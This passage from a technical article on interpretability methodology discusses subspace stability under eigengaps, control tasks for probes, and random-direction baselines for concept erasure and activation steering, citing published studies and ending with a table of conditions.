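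The Mahalanobis cosine needs its own null distribution. For two uniformly random weight vectors in the ten-direction layer, its standard deviation is about 0.10, for the same reason that independent activation vectors have cosines of that size.

### Whether the subspace is stable

Before comparing a learned subspace with any null, it is worth checking that a second sample gives the same subspace. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) applies a classical bound to this problem. Up to a constant factor, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most the error in the estimated matrix divided by the eigengap (the difference between the kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues).

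In the ten-direction example, the eigengap after the tenth direction is 49. With 2,000 examples, each estimated strong component has about 99 percent of its squared length in the true ten-dimensional subspace. The extra ten components in a 20-dimensional subspace would be arbitrary and would change with the sample, because the remaining variances are all equal. *Fisher-IRG* (2026), which measures how far subspaces move between resampled datasets, also warns that a larger k can bring in directions with weak eigengaps.

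Very large samples can make up for a small eigengap. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) compared the principal components of small image patches from two halves of a dataset, with 27 million patches in each. The ninth and tenth components had variances of 0.128 and 0.126, yet each had a cosine of 0.99 with its counterpart in the other half.

Huang tested the criterion only on simulated data. Its matrix, the average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h, does not involve the labels, so a large eigengap shows that the strongest directions are stable but not that they carry the property. *Geometric Stability* (2026) took a more direct approach, fitting probes to 100 random halves of the features in each of 170 vision models. The match between representation and task predicted the variation in accuracy more consistently than the stability of the representation's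 geometry did.

### What the usual controls hold fixed

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads a property from the representation or learns the task on its own. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one in every occurrence. The activations, the type of probe and the set of labels stay the same, but the labels no longer follow grammar. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real labels and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5.

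Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because each word has only one label and the ideal solution is to memorise a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the network was untrained, so that accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.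 That conclusion is a little strong, because selectivity also rises when a representation makes individual words harder to identify.

An untrained network keeps the architecture and the inputs but removes the effects of training. Measurements of reverse R² showed that such a network can still preserve strong patterns from its input. Quigley used a finer control, retraining word embeddings on text with the words shuffled, which preserves the training method and the word frequencies but destroys the contexts. The shuffled embeddings showed at most 13 percent of the original shortfall in local dimension, so most of that shortfall depends on which words occur together.

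When researchers erase a concept and compare the result with removing random directions, the control matches the number of dimensions deleted but not the amount of variance. In the ten-direction layer, removing ten uniformly random directions deletes 1 percent of the variance, removing ten covariance-matched directions deletes about 9 percent, and removing the ten strong directions deletes 34 percent. An erasure that removes strong directions can therefore do more damage than the uniform control even if the concept is irrelevant.

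The result of the comparison also depends on the erasure method. Iterative nullspace projection, used in *Amnesic Probing*, repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its directions, often hundreds in total. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal harmed the model more than this method did in two of three cases, so those cases provide no evidence that the model uses the concept. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. LEACE whitens the activations before projecting (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026). In *LEACE* (2023), the random control for erasing parts of speech had a rank of only 18.

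Steering experiments change a model's behaviour by adding a vector, often a difference between class averages, to its activations. A random vector of the same length controls for the size of the change, but it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction reduced the frequency of social events in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The chosen directions had much larger effects, but a single draw is weak evidence about random directions in general. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions, and its average standardised effects, which were around 5, varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 across those directions.

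*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with isotropic directions, with random directions within the top eight principal components, and with a version made by randomly flipping the sign of each paired difference before averaging. Sign flipping keeps the same examples and construction method, but the result can still resemble the original vector. If the squared length of the true average difference is a tenth of the total variance of the differences, a sign-flipped vector has an average squared cosine of about 0.08 with that true average, regardless of the number of pairs. Such a control can itself change behaviour and make the original vector look less specific than it is.

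*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also controlled for unintended disruption, using random directions that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vector shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. The shift stayed near zero for these random directions, for vectors from shuffled labels, and for random vectors of equal length. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the vector's length, covariance or general disruption.

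### Conditions for each kind of question

The table lists what must be true before a calculation can use a uniformly random subspace in place of a learned one. The middle column covers the subspace's orientation relative to the units, and the last covers its relationship to the target and the data.

| Question | Orientation relative to the units | Target and data |
|---|---|---|
| Do the angles avoid exactly 0 and 90 degrees? | Any distribution with a smooth density, if the dimensions allow it | No exact structure, such as inputs that are always blank |
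| What fraction of a target does the subspace capture on average? | Unchanged by swapping units or flipping their signs | Subspace independent of the target |
| How much does that fraction vary? | Unchanged by any rotation | Subspace independent of the target |
| What is a least-squares probe's average error? | Unchanged by swapping units or flipping their signs | Subspace independent of the target, and isotropic Gaussian activations or a close equivalent |
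| Does the projection preserve all distances in a set of points? | Unchanged by any rotation, with k large enough for the number of points | Points fixed before the draw |
| What is the worst case over all targets? | No orientation helps when k is less than d | Some target always lies entirely outside the subspace |
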